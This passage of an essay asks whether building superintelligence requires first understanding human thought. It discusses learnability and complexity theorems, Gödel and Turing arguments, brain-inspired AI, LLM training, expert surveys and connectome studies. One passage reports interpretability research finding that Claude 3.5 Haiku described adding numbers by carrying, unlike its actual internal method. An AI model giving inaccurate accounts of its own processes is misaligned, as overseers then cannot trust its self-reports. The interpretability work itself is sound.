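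Hard problems often have easy cases. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, yet in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern fully general methods as problems grow without limit. That is too sweeping, since modern encryption relies on problems that are hard in practice. But the post does identify a weakness in the forecast about the next few decades, because a theorem about problems that grow without limit can't by itself establish what engineers will manage at any particular size.

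Some human behaviour is unlearnable. A person with pen and paper can encrypt a message using a secret key, and no amount of training would let a machine predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy accepts this but finds it uninteresting, because nobody else could predict the result either. Such cases would also have to make up nearly all of human behaviour to repair the proof, since Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat chance on average.

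Guerzhoy says that any future proof would face a difficulty separate from the mistake in the existing one. Every learning method favours some patterns over others, a tendency known as its *inductive bias*. The networks that first did well on ImageNet look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs because an ear looks much the same wherever it appears. To prove that human behaviour is unlearnable, one would have to show that no workable method has a bias that suits it. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-level AI is possible.

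His criticism of the proof seems right to me as far as it goes, and language models give another, practical reason to doubt the proof. They predict the next word of unfamiliar text far better than chance, which looks like the low standard that van Rooij and colleagues say AI cannot meet. The researchers could reply that text is only part of human behaviour and that performance will collapse in more complex situations, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

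Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. His *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) added an argument from evolution. If no physical process can tractably produce creatures with human-level language, then our evolution on Earth was exponentially unlikely. He would sooner doubt the standard belief about NP-hard problems than accept that. This is a good reply to the broad claim that nobody can feasibly *create* a human-level mind, but it doesn't affect the theorem itself, because evolution didn't involve learning from samples of human behaviour.

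### Superintelligence without imitation

Even a repaired theorem would be about imitating people, which a superintelligence need not do. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers instantly and without mistakes, so it outperforms people at arithmetic without behaving like them. Similarly, engineers can train a system to prove theorems by rewarding valid proofs, whether or not they resemble a mathematician's. Van Rooij and colleagues say their result covers "human-level" as well as "human-like" AI, but their formal problem measures only similarity to humans.

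They also extend the argument to the science of the mind, claiming that explaining minds, like creating them, cannot be automated. Here they draw on earlier work by their co-author Patricia Rich and others. The blog post *Intractability in cognitive science* (2025) describes that work's main character, Dr Conjectura, who knows how a system behaves and something about its inner workings, and wants to infer the process that explains the behaviour. Rich and her colleagues prove that this problem is intractable too. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, 2025) suggests more cautiously that complexity barriers may be one reason neuroscientists have found so few reliable links between brain measurements and behaviour.

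These results matter for whether people can reach a theory of human intelligence, but they have much the same gap as the Ingenia theorem. Neuroscientists need to explain only one kind of brain, not every possible system. That brain grows from a compact genome, and they can cut it open, stimulate it and record its activity. Similarly, physicists have found quite a few real laws, even though no fast method could find every conceivable law of physics from data.

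Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make a different claim, that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that thinking takes place in "non-ergodic" environments, where even a very long record of the past doesn't reveal how often things will happen in future. Both descriptions may well be true, but people manage in non-ergodic environments without an exact model of them. A machine also doesn't need to capture a person's behaviour to be better than that person at chemistry.

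### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

An older argument tries to show that human minds can do something no computer can. It starts from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931, which is about *formal systems*, sets of axioms with rules for deriving theorems. The theorem applies to any formal system that is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its opposite), can express basic arithmetic, and has axioms and rules that a computer could apply. For every such system, there is a statement about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

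Gödel constructed a statement, usually called G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it would contradict itself. So if the system is consistent, it can't prove G, which means G is true.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this shows people are not machines. Suppose someone says that your mathematical reasoning is just a certain computer program running. The program corresponds to a formal system with its own G. You can see that G is true and the program can't prove it, so you are not that program. The same argument applies to any other program. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books from 1989 and 1994. The blog post *Mind mechanism and materialism* (2025), which favours their side, takes such arguments to suggest that human mathematical insight goes beyond what any algorithm can do.

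The standard reply is that you can see G is true only if you know that the system is consistent. You can prove that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, but the system can prove that too. To outdo the machine, you would have to know that the system describing your own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. Nobody knows this about themselves, and even great logicians have been wrong about simpler cases. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms on which Gottlob Frege had spent years trying to base arithmetic.

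Penrose answers that mathematicians can find and correct their mistakes, so the argument should consider what they would accept after careful thought. Even then, mathematicians might be following a reliable program without being able to identify it or prove that it is reliable. Gödel, who did not believe that the mind is a machine, accepted that his theorem leaves this possibility open.

Even if Penrose were right, the consequences for superintelligence would be limited. He thinks the brain may use a physical process, connected with an unfinished theory of gravity, that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Engineers might then need to understand this mechanism of the brain after all and build it into their machines. But a machine without it might still surpass people in virtually every domain, since very little of human thinking involves recognising that Gödel's statements are true.

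### The halting problem

Some programs eventually halt and others run forever. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine which will happen in every case. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Given the text of any program and any input, H would correctly report whether that program halts on that input. We could then use H to write a program D, which takes the text of a program P and checks whether P would halt if given its own text as input. D then runs forever if P would halt, and halts if P would run forever.

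Suppose D runs on its own text. If H reports that D will halt, D runs forever. If H reports that D will run forever, D halts. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because of how it looks in a table. Each row below is a program and each column is the text of a program used as input.

| | text of P1 | text of P2 | text of P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | **halts** | runs forever | halts |
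| P2 | halts | **runs forever** | runs forever |
| P3 | runs forever | halts | **halts** |
| D | runs forever | halts | runs forever |

D does the opposite of each entry on the diagonal, so it differs from every row in at least one place. But a complete list of programs would have to include D.

Gödel's theorem follows easily, at least for systems that prove only true statements. Mathematicians can translate "program P halts on this input" into a statement about whole numbers. If a system could prove or disprove every such statement, a computer could go through all possible proofs until it found one that settled whether P halts. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so every such system leaves some of these statements undecided.

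Greater intelligence doesn't get around this limit. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that any intelligent machine is a physical object, that quantum mechanics seems to govern all physical objects, and that an ordinary computer can simulate any quantum system given enough time. Even a machine that threw entangled particles into a black hole and decoded the radiation could compute nothing that an ordinary computer couldn't. Fox accepts that this is a well-supported belief about physics and not a theorem, and Penrose would reject it. But even if new physics let machines solve the halting problem for ordinary computers, Turing's argument would apply to those machines too, and none of them could solve the halting problem for its own kind.

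The theorem only rules out a single method that works for every program. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can check these even numbers in turn and halt if it finds an exception. H would settle the conjecture by reporting whether this program halts. H can't exist, but somebody may still prove the conjecture another way.

### Computational irreducibility

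Scientists may know the rules that govern a system and still be unable to predict what it will do. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) that this is why AI will never solve all of science. A system is *computationally irreducible* if no way of predicting its behavior takes much less work than following it step by step.

Wolfram's best-known examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white, with a rule that determines the next row. Under one rule, a cell becomes black if it or either of its neighbours was black. Starting from one black cell, the black area grows by one cell on each side at every step, so we can work out that it will be 2,000,001 cells wide after a million steps without running the automaton.

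Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. If a cell's left neighbour was white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour was black. If the left neighbour was black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbour were both white. From one black cell, written as 1, the pattern begins like this:

```
        1
       1 1 1
      1 1 0 0 1
     1 1 0 1 1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

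The left edge soon becomes regular, but the middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues with no obvious pattern. In *A New Kind of Science*, a retrospective on his 2002 book, Wolfram says that we can't "outrun" a rule like this. We would have to work through the rows to learn the colour of the millionth cell in the column.

Wolfram also trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters to predict a cellular automaton, using 32 million examples that each showed how a row of 64 cells developed. It predicted the simple regions well but got the complicated ones only roughly right. The network was tiny by current standards, and Wolfram says that better methods might change the result. A superintelligence also wouldn't have to guess, because it could run the rule.

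His general claim is harder to assess because much of it is unproven. In 2019, he offered a prize for settling whether rule 30's middle column has a shortcut, which nobody knew at the time. He relies on a hypothesis he calls the "Principle of Computational Equivalence", which holds that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. *Why Stephen Wolfram's research program is a dead end* (2020), a hostile blog post, says that the book's only notable scientific result is a proof that a different automaton, rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can. That proof supports part of his case. If rule 110 can run any program, no general method can predict everything it will eventually do, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

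Wolfram accepts that science works well in what he calls "pockets of computational reducibility", where shortcuts exist. A reader's comment on his essay gives the example of a gas, whose pressure, volume and temperature follow a simple law even though the paths of its molecules don't. Wolfram thinks there are infinitely many of these pockets and that there will always be "more to discover". He also raises the possibility that everything people want to know lies inside them. He doubts this because natural events often raise awkward questions that we can't avoid, but he doesn't prove it false.

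### Endless questions and important ones

There are infinitely many possible questions, since addition alone supplies infinitely many sums. Gödel's and Turing's theorems also show that no fixed procedure can answer every question, even in arithmetic. However long a superintelligence had been working, it would sometimes need new axioms or methods to keep settling new questions. This rules out completing inquiry in the most literal sense, in which somebody has found the answer to every question.

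These theorems don't show whether the remaining questions would be worth asking. Most programs interest no one, and a superintelligence might one day have nothing left to investigate except whether such programs halt. Horgan could accept every theorem in this section and still think the great discoveries are nearly over. Deutsch thinks knowledge can grow forever, but he would need another argument to show that the growth will matter.

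People care about some of the questions that no general method can answer. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a procedure to determine whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no general method can tell from a description of a quantum material whether it has a "spectral gap", an energy difference that affects how the material behaves at low temperatures. Their proof concerns idealised materials of unlimited size, and physicists can still measure the gap in a particular sample. As with Goldbach's conjecture, researchers can often answer the individual questions they care about without a method that answers all of them.

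Finding an answer can also take too long even when one exists. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* argues that resolving open questions in mathematics is inherently difficult, which limits what automation can be expected to do. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of a given length. If there were a fast enough method, he wrote, machines could completely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, even though no machine could settle every question. Mathematics would then go on forever without human mathematicians. Most computer scientists now believe that no such method exists. But mathematicians don't have one either, so a machine could still replace them by finding proofs sooner than they do.

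## How AI systems were built, and how much brain science went into them

The founders of AI expected to describe thinking before they built it. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a workshop at Dartmouth College based on a conjecture, quoted in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), that comes close to saying a theory of human intelligence must come first. If that were right, the big advances in AI should have followed advances in explaining thought, but most didn't.

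### What engineers took from the brain

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a very simplified neuron. It receives signals that are either on or off, and it fires if the number that are on reaches a threshold. With two inputs, it computes the logical operation "and" if the threshold is two, because both must be on, and "or" if the threshold is one. A network of such units can therefore do logic, though nobody had shown that people reason this way.

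The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added learning in 1958. His perceptron multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. The training rule raises the weights of the inputs that were on if the perceptron wrongly outputs "no", and lowers them if it wrongly outputs "yes".

A single perceptron cannot learn some simple tasks, such as telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with several layers can, but training them requires working out how much each weight in the earlier layers contributed to a mistake. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, does this with the chain rule of calculus. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, objected in 1989 that real neurons have no obvious way to send such precise error signals backwards. Engineers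 have kept using backpropagation, although neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain does anything similar.

Convolutional networks, which came to dominate computer vision, are a better example of borrowing from brain science. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to light in particular places on the retina. Kunihiko Fukushima based his 1980 neocognitron on their findings, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits.

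In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, the Harvard neuroscientist Gershman (2024) went back to what Hubel and Wiesel had reported. Convolutional networks assume that all the units doing a given job are shifted copies of one another. But the cells in the cat responded to areas that ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across and differed in shape, and some cells responded to only one eye while others responded to both.

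The assumption was wrong about cats, but it was useful to engineers because it greatly reduced the number of weights a network had to learn. A network that processes a picture of 100 by 100 pixels through a 5 by 5 window can place that window in 9,216 positions. It would have to learn 230,400 weights if each position had its own, but only 25 if all positions shared the same ones. Fukushima and LeCun kept the useful part of a real finding about the brain's mechanisms and ignored the rest, and they did not need a theory of how animals see or how people think to do so.

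### Dopamine and the theory that came first

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. Its name and original problem come from psychologists' work on how animals learn, and it has also contributed to brain science.

In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a method called temporal-difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate of how much reward it can expect from each situation. After each step it calculates an error:

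error = reward just received + reward now expected − reward previously expected

It then adjusts its earlier estimate to make the error smaller. (The full version also counts distant rewards for less than immediate ones.)

Suppose a light repeatedly comes on shortly before a monkey gets juice worth 1 unit. At first the monkey expects nothing, so the error is 0 at the light and 1 at the juice. Once it has learned the pattern, the error is 1 at the light, which comes as a surprise, and 0 at the juice, which the monkey now expects. If the light comes on but no juice follows, the error is −1 when the juice was due.

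Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys as they learned that a light predicted juice. The neurons fired at the juice before learning and at the light afterwards, and they went quiet when expected juice failed to arrive. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained this firing as a temporal-difference error. They could recognise the error because computer scientists had already worked out the equation for it.

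Gershman points out that Sutton and Barto published models of animal conditioning in 1981 and 1990, using largely the same experimental results, but only the 1990 model used temporal-difference learning. He argues that if the results had been enough to suggest the method, Sutton and Barto would have found it by 1981. This shows that the animal data were not sufficient, but they may still have been useful, since Sutton and Barto might never have worked on the problem without them.

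Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues make the opposite case in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 review by researchers at DeepMind, the company Demis Hassabis co-founded. They argue that a better understanding of brains "could play a vital role in building intelligent machines", which is a much weaker claim than saying it must. Gershman and Hassabis largely agree about which ideas AI researchers borrowed.

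### What AI researchers cite

Citations give a rough measure of how much one field draws on another. Frank, Wang and colleagues traced them from 1950 onwards in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (2019), and found that early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, whereas modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. One team member's project page, *evolution of AI*, mentions a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science". According to the blog post *After 1990 AI stopped citing work in psychology [empirical evidence]* (2024), the study's chart shows citations of psychology peaking in the mid-1960s and falling until 1990.

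The post's title goes too far, because AI researchers still cite psychology. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) counted 3.1 million citations in about 77,000 papers on language processing. Computer science received 81.8% of them, linguistics 7.6% and psychology 2.6%. Computer science's share rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Psychology's share of the citations outside computer science was growing, and Wahle and colleagues think this is probably because more applications deal with emotion and well-being.

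Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Incomplete Bridge* that about a quarter of language-model papers from leading venues (1,006 of 3,962) cited at least one work of psychology. But the most-cited individual works are mostly tools for evaluating models. The top two are statistical methods for measuring how much people agree when they label the same items, and most of the others in the top ten are also about measuring or testing, such as experiments on whether children and chimpanzees understand what others believe.

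Jiang and colleagues count some neuroscience as psychology. Research on how brains and minds learn, including brain imaging, is one of the two groups of psychology papers that language-model researchers cite most. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign of how much the field owes to neuroscience and cognitive psychology, but the group also includes some of the experiments on children and chimpanzees, so its popularity doesn't show how much the field owes to neuroscience alone. Citations can also overstate or understate influence. Fukushima cited Hubel and Wiesel while contradicting them, and hardly anyone who trains a network today cites McCulloch and Pitts. Citation counts also cast some doubt on how widely AI has influenced brain science. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) reports that citations of AI-related papers have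 had limited spread within neuroscience, apart from peaks in 1976 and 1989. The dopamine theory may be unusual among AI ideas in how much it has influenced neuroscience.

### Training a language model

Looking at what engineers do is a better way to find out whether they need a theory of human thought. They make a large language model in roughly five steps.

1. *Preparing the text.* Engineers collect trillions of words and split them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
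2. *Pre-training.* A network whose weights start out random reads the text and gives a probability for every possible next token. The engineers' program computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that really came next. If *p* was 0.1 the penalty is 2.3, and if it was 0.5 the penalty is 0.7. Backpropagation finds how each weight affects the penalty, and gradient descent changes all the weights slightly to reduce it.
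3. *Instruction tuning.* The engineers repeat this on examples of requests followed by good answers, so that the model learns to respond to a question instead of, say, adding more questions.
4. *Learning from preferences.* People choose the better of two answers. A second network learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to produce answers with higher scores.
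5. *Practice on problems with checkable answers.* The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, software checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones.

The fourth step contains the nearest thing to a theory of human thought. Engineers usually assume that if two answers have scores *a* and *b*, a person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(*b*−*a*)). When *a* is 2 points higher than *b*, that probability is about 88%. The formula is closely related to a model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. But it describes only how often people will choose one answer over another, not how they think about either.

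Psychology also had some influence on the network's design. Most language models are transformers, whose central operation is called "attention". For each token, the network calculates how relevant the earlier tokens are and combines information from them in proportion. Jiang and colleagues trace this idea to psychologists' research on selective attention, which began with questions such as how a person at a party follows one conversation among many. They also warn that the word means different things in the two fields. A person listens to one speaker largely at the expense of the others, while a transformer compares every earlier token at once. An engineer can write the operation as a few multiplications without knowing the psychology.

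Training therefore uses some loose ideas from brain science and psychology, plus a small formula about choice, but no theory of how a person gets from a problem to an idea.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) thinks successful AI usually comes about this way. His influential essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that use more and more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The lesson is bitter because researchers enjoy building in their own knowledge, and because doing so works for a while.

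Sutton concludes from several examples that programs built around "how we think we think" eventually lose. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, teams that used statistics and more computation beat teams that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes with networks that learn.

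Sutton's examples are well chosen, but he selected them himself, and he admits that vision networks keep convolution, which is a piece of built-in knowledge. The lesson also depends on computation continuing to get cheaper. In a field where computation had stopped getting cheaper, human knowledge might be the only way to improve.

Sutton's view that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" is much like Paul Allen and Mark Greaves's complexity brake. Allen and Greaves inferred that AI would have to wait a very long time for science to sort out the complexity, whereas Sutton infers that researchers should stop trying to describe it and instead build systems that can learn it for themselves. The evidence since 2011 supports his inference much better than theirs.

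Language models only partly fit his lesson, because they use enormous amounts of computation but learn mostly from human writing. The record therefore shows that engineers can build AI without a theory of thought when they have a vast amount of human writing to train it on. It is weaker evidence about a system meant to go far beyond anything people have written. In the fifth step of training, though, a model practises on problems whose answers can be checked, so it can learn from solutions that no person wrote.

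### What experts expected in 2012 and 2013

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked. Of the 549 people asked, 170 replied.

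| Approach | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Methods discovered by computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Methods modelled on evolution | 29.0% |
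| Other methods that somebody already knows | 23.7% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| The theory of algorithmic complexity | 20.7% |
| Nothing will ever help | 17.8% |
| Swarms of simple agents | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

The top three approaches all involve studying the mind or brain. (Integrated cognitive architectures are programs that combine memory, perception and reasoning in one design, often modelled on a psychological theory.) Language models came mainly from the next three, which are neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets.

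The experts were not clearly wrong. Only about 14 more people chose cognitive science than neural networks, and many may have chosen both. The question was also about a machine that can do most professions, which might yet need more cognitive science than language models have used. The sample leaned heavily towards the conferences on general intelligence, which supplied 72 of the 170 replies, while only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors answered. Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between the groups except on whole brain emulation, chosen by 46% of the general-intelligence group and none of the most-cited authors.

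They also report an earlier poll, taken in 2006 at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop. The organisers asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Of the 89 who answered, 45 said it would take more than fifty years or never happen, and five said people already understood enough. Anyone who agreed with the majority and believed understanding must come first would have expected no thinking machine before 2056. That forecast could still come true for a machine that equals people at everything, but it would have been a poor guide to AI progress over the next twenty years.

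### What the systems can do and how far anyone can explain it

In July 2025 experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In 2026 models solved mathematical problems that had been open for years, and one model suggested the wording of Heidari and Mohseni's test. Most people would once have said these tasks required thought, and nobody programmed the models with a method for any of them.

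Nobody can fully explain how the models do them, either. Jiang and colleagues describe the models' internal mechanisms as "largely opaque". Interpretability researchers try to explain what goes on inside trained networks. They have a great advantage over neuroscientists because they can read every weight and rerun any calculation exactly, but their explanations are still partial.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that traced how it adds 36 and 59. One group of components estimates roughly how large the answer is, another works out that it must end in 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The model had learned to explain addition differently from the way it adds, presumably because its training text included people's explanations.

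The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to studying more limited questions with practical uses. That shift reflects expert opinion about which research will be useful soonest, and it doesn't prove that complete explanations are impossible.

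The addition example is good evidence that, at least for arithmetic, understanding need not come first. Anthropic's engineers built a model that could add, and discovered its method only afterwards. A theory of how people add would not have helped them, since the model does it differently.

### Whether this route stops short

All this evidence comes from existing systems, and a method can work well for years and then stop improving. Several prominent researchers think this will happen to language models.

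Sutton is one of them. In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him about whether language models are a dead end. According to the summary *Richard Sutton father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, he said that they are "about mimicking people", while reinforcement learning is about understanding the world. He considers having a goal essential to intelligence and wants systems that learn from the results of their own actions. About a week later, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel accepted several of Sutton's criticisms, including that models stop learning after training, but argued that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. Current training practice supports Patel, because reinforcement learning on hard problems works much better when the model already knows enough to solve some of them.

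LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, has long argued that AI systems can't learn enough from text alone. In lectures he compares a large model's training text with what a four-year-old has seen. The text is about 30 trillion tokens, or 90 trillion bytes, and would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 115 trillion bytes. LeCun concludes that machines should learn how the world works mainly from video and other sensory data. His arithmetic shows how much information text leaves out, but much of what a child sees is repetitive, and blind children grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else with almost no visual input.

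Many researchers share these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) convened a panel on the future of AI research and surveyed 475 people, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The panel said that current systems were weak at long-term planning and causal reasoning and couldn't learn continuously. It worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, before the results in mathematics, so its list describes an earlier generation of models. The survey question also covered only scaling, while engineers have kept changing their methods as well as adding computation.

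Engineers may not need a theory of human thought even if the critics are right about language models. Sutton proposes a system that learns from experience, and LeCun proposes one that learns from video. In both cases, the system's knowledge and ways of thinking would come from learning rather than from its designers. The Decoder also reports that 60% of the AAAI respondents expected at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking to be symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit symbols according to rules. Symbolic methods would require more deliberate design, but people can design rules for reasoning without knowing how humans reason, as the chess programmers did.

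Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories has higher hopes for brain science. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), he writes that researchers now have full wiring diagrams and brain-scale computers, which let them reject bad ideas about how the brain works. He predicts that "true brain-inspired algorithms" will come soon, and thinks they will help explain the brain as well as improve AI.

If he is right, the first benefit may be efficiency. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words a language model needs. When Harvard set up an institute to study natural and artificial intelligence, Gershman suggested limiting its computers to the power of a light bulb to force the researchers to learn from the brain, but the directors didn't take his advice.

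## Experiments that test how well brains and minds are understood

Brad Aimone's hopes for brain science rest partly on wiring diagrams. Biologists have had one for a small worm since 1986, long enough to see how much it reveals. Researchers have since mapped the whole brain of a fly, tried the methods of neuroscience on a computer chip that engineers already understand, and trained a language model to predict what people do in psychology experiments. The results suggest that predicting what a brain will do, copying it and explaining how it works are separate achievements.

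### The worm with 302 neurons

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, although some researchers now count 300. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), John White's team took about 15 years to map the connections between these neurons, tracing them with coloured pens on printed electron-microscope images. The team's 1986 diagram combined parts of five worms and showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between neurons.

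Forty years later, nobody can reproduce the worm's full behaviour on a computer. OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls, but it can't yet find food by smell, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the model's neurons to its body but not back again. In BAAIWorm, from 2024, signals pass both ways, and the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does. But it includes only 136 neurons, and its makers could check just five of them against electrical recordings. They adjusted the synapses' properties until the model's activity looked right.

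None of these simulations includes neuropeptides, small molecules that neurons release and that can drift to other neurons without a direct connection. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how much a wiring diagram misses. They used light to switch on one neuron at a time in 113 worms and recorded which others responded. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head, and 1,310 of these passed their strict test for a reliable response.

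They then simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram. Pairs predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more, but across all pairs the predictions were less accurate than assuming that every pair responds by the average amount. Fitting the strength and sign of each connection helped, but the agreement was still poor. It was somewhat better in mutant worms that lack the usual way of releasing neuropeptides, which suggests that some of the missing signals travel outside the wiring. Randi and colleagues had to hold the worms still, and their modified worms were less active than normal ones, so the results might differ in freely moving worms.

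Another team ignored the wiring and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks can predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even with that many recordings, the networks would predict the worm's activity without showing how its neurons produce it.

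### Neuroscience on a computer chip

It is unclear from the worm whether researchers need more data or better methods. This is hard to tell with a brain, because nobody knows the right answer to check results against. The parable *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* illustrates this with an imaginary neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She discovers that a computer needs its video card to display video, but she still has no idea how a computer works.

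Jonas and Kording ran a real version of this test in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They chose the MOS 6502, a chip from the Apple I and the Commodore 64 that is almost identical to the one in an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly and record everything. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours and applied standard neuroscience methods.

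| Method | What it found | What is true of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,560 removals stopped every game, 1,565 stopped none, and the rest stopped some games but not others | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel | A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness | The examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
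| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether activity in one region helps to predict activity in another | Some real influences between regions | The method also missed one real influence and reported a false one |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip computes |

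An electrical engineering student learns that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. None of the methods revealed this, even with perfect data.

Jonas and Kording discuss several objections based on the differences between brains and chips. A brain is noisy, evolved rather than designed, and does far more things at once. A neuron may also have thousands of inputs, while a transistor has only three terminals. They reply that most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand. A better objection is that their experiments were crude. The simulated chip only started the games and never played them, and Jonas and Kording admit that removing transistors would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single calculation. Good neuroscientists try to isolate one ability in this way, as Hubel and Wiesel did when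 they showed cats simple spots and bars of light. But behaviours that use only one kind of computation are often very hard to find.

The study therefore shows that some common methods can produce plausible results without producing understanding, and that collecting more data doesn't fix this. It doesn't show that neuroscience is hopeless. People can understand this chip, because people designed it, yet the methods still failed. So when the same methods fail on a brain, that is not good evidence of anything like McGinn's cognitive closure.

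### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project aimed to simulate a human brain while other researchers were struggling to simulate worms. The European Commission chose it in 2013 as a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Its first leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in a 2009 talk that a human brain could be built within ten years.

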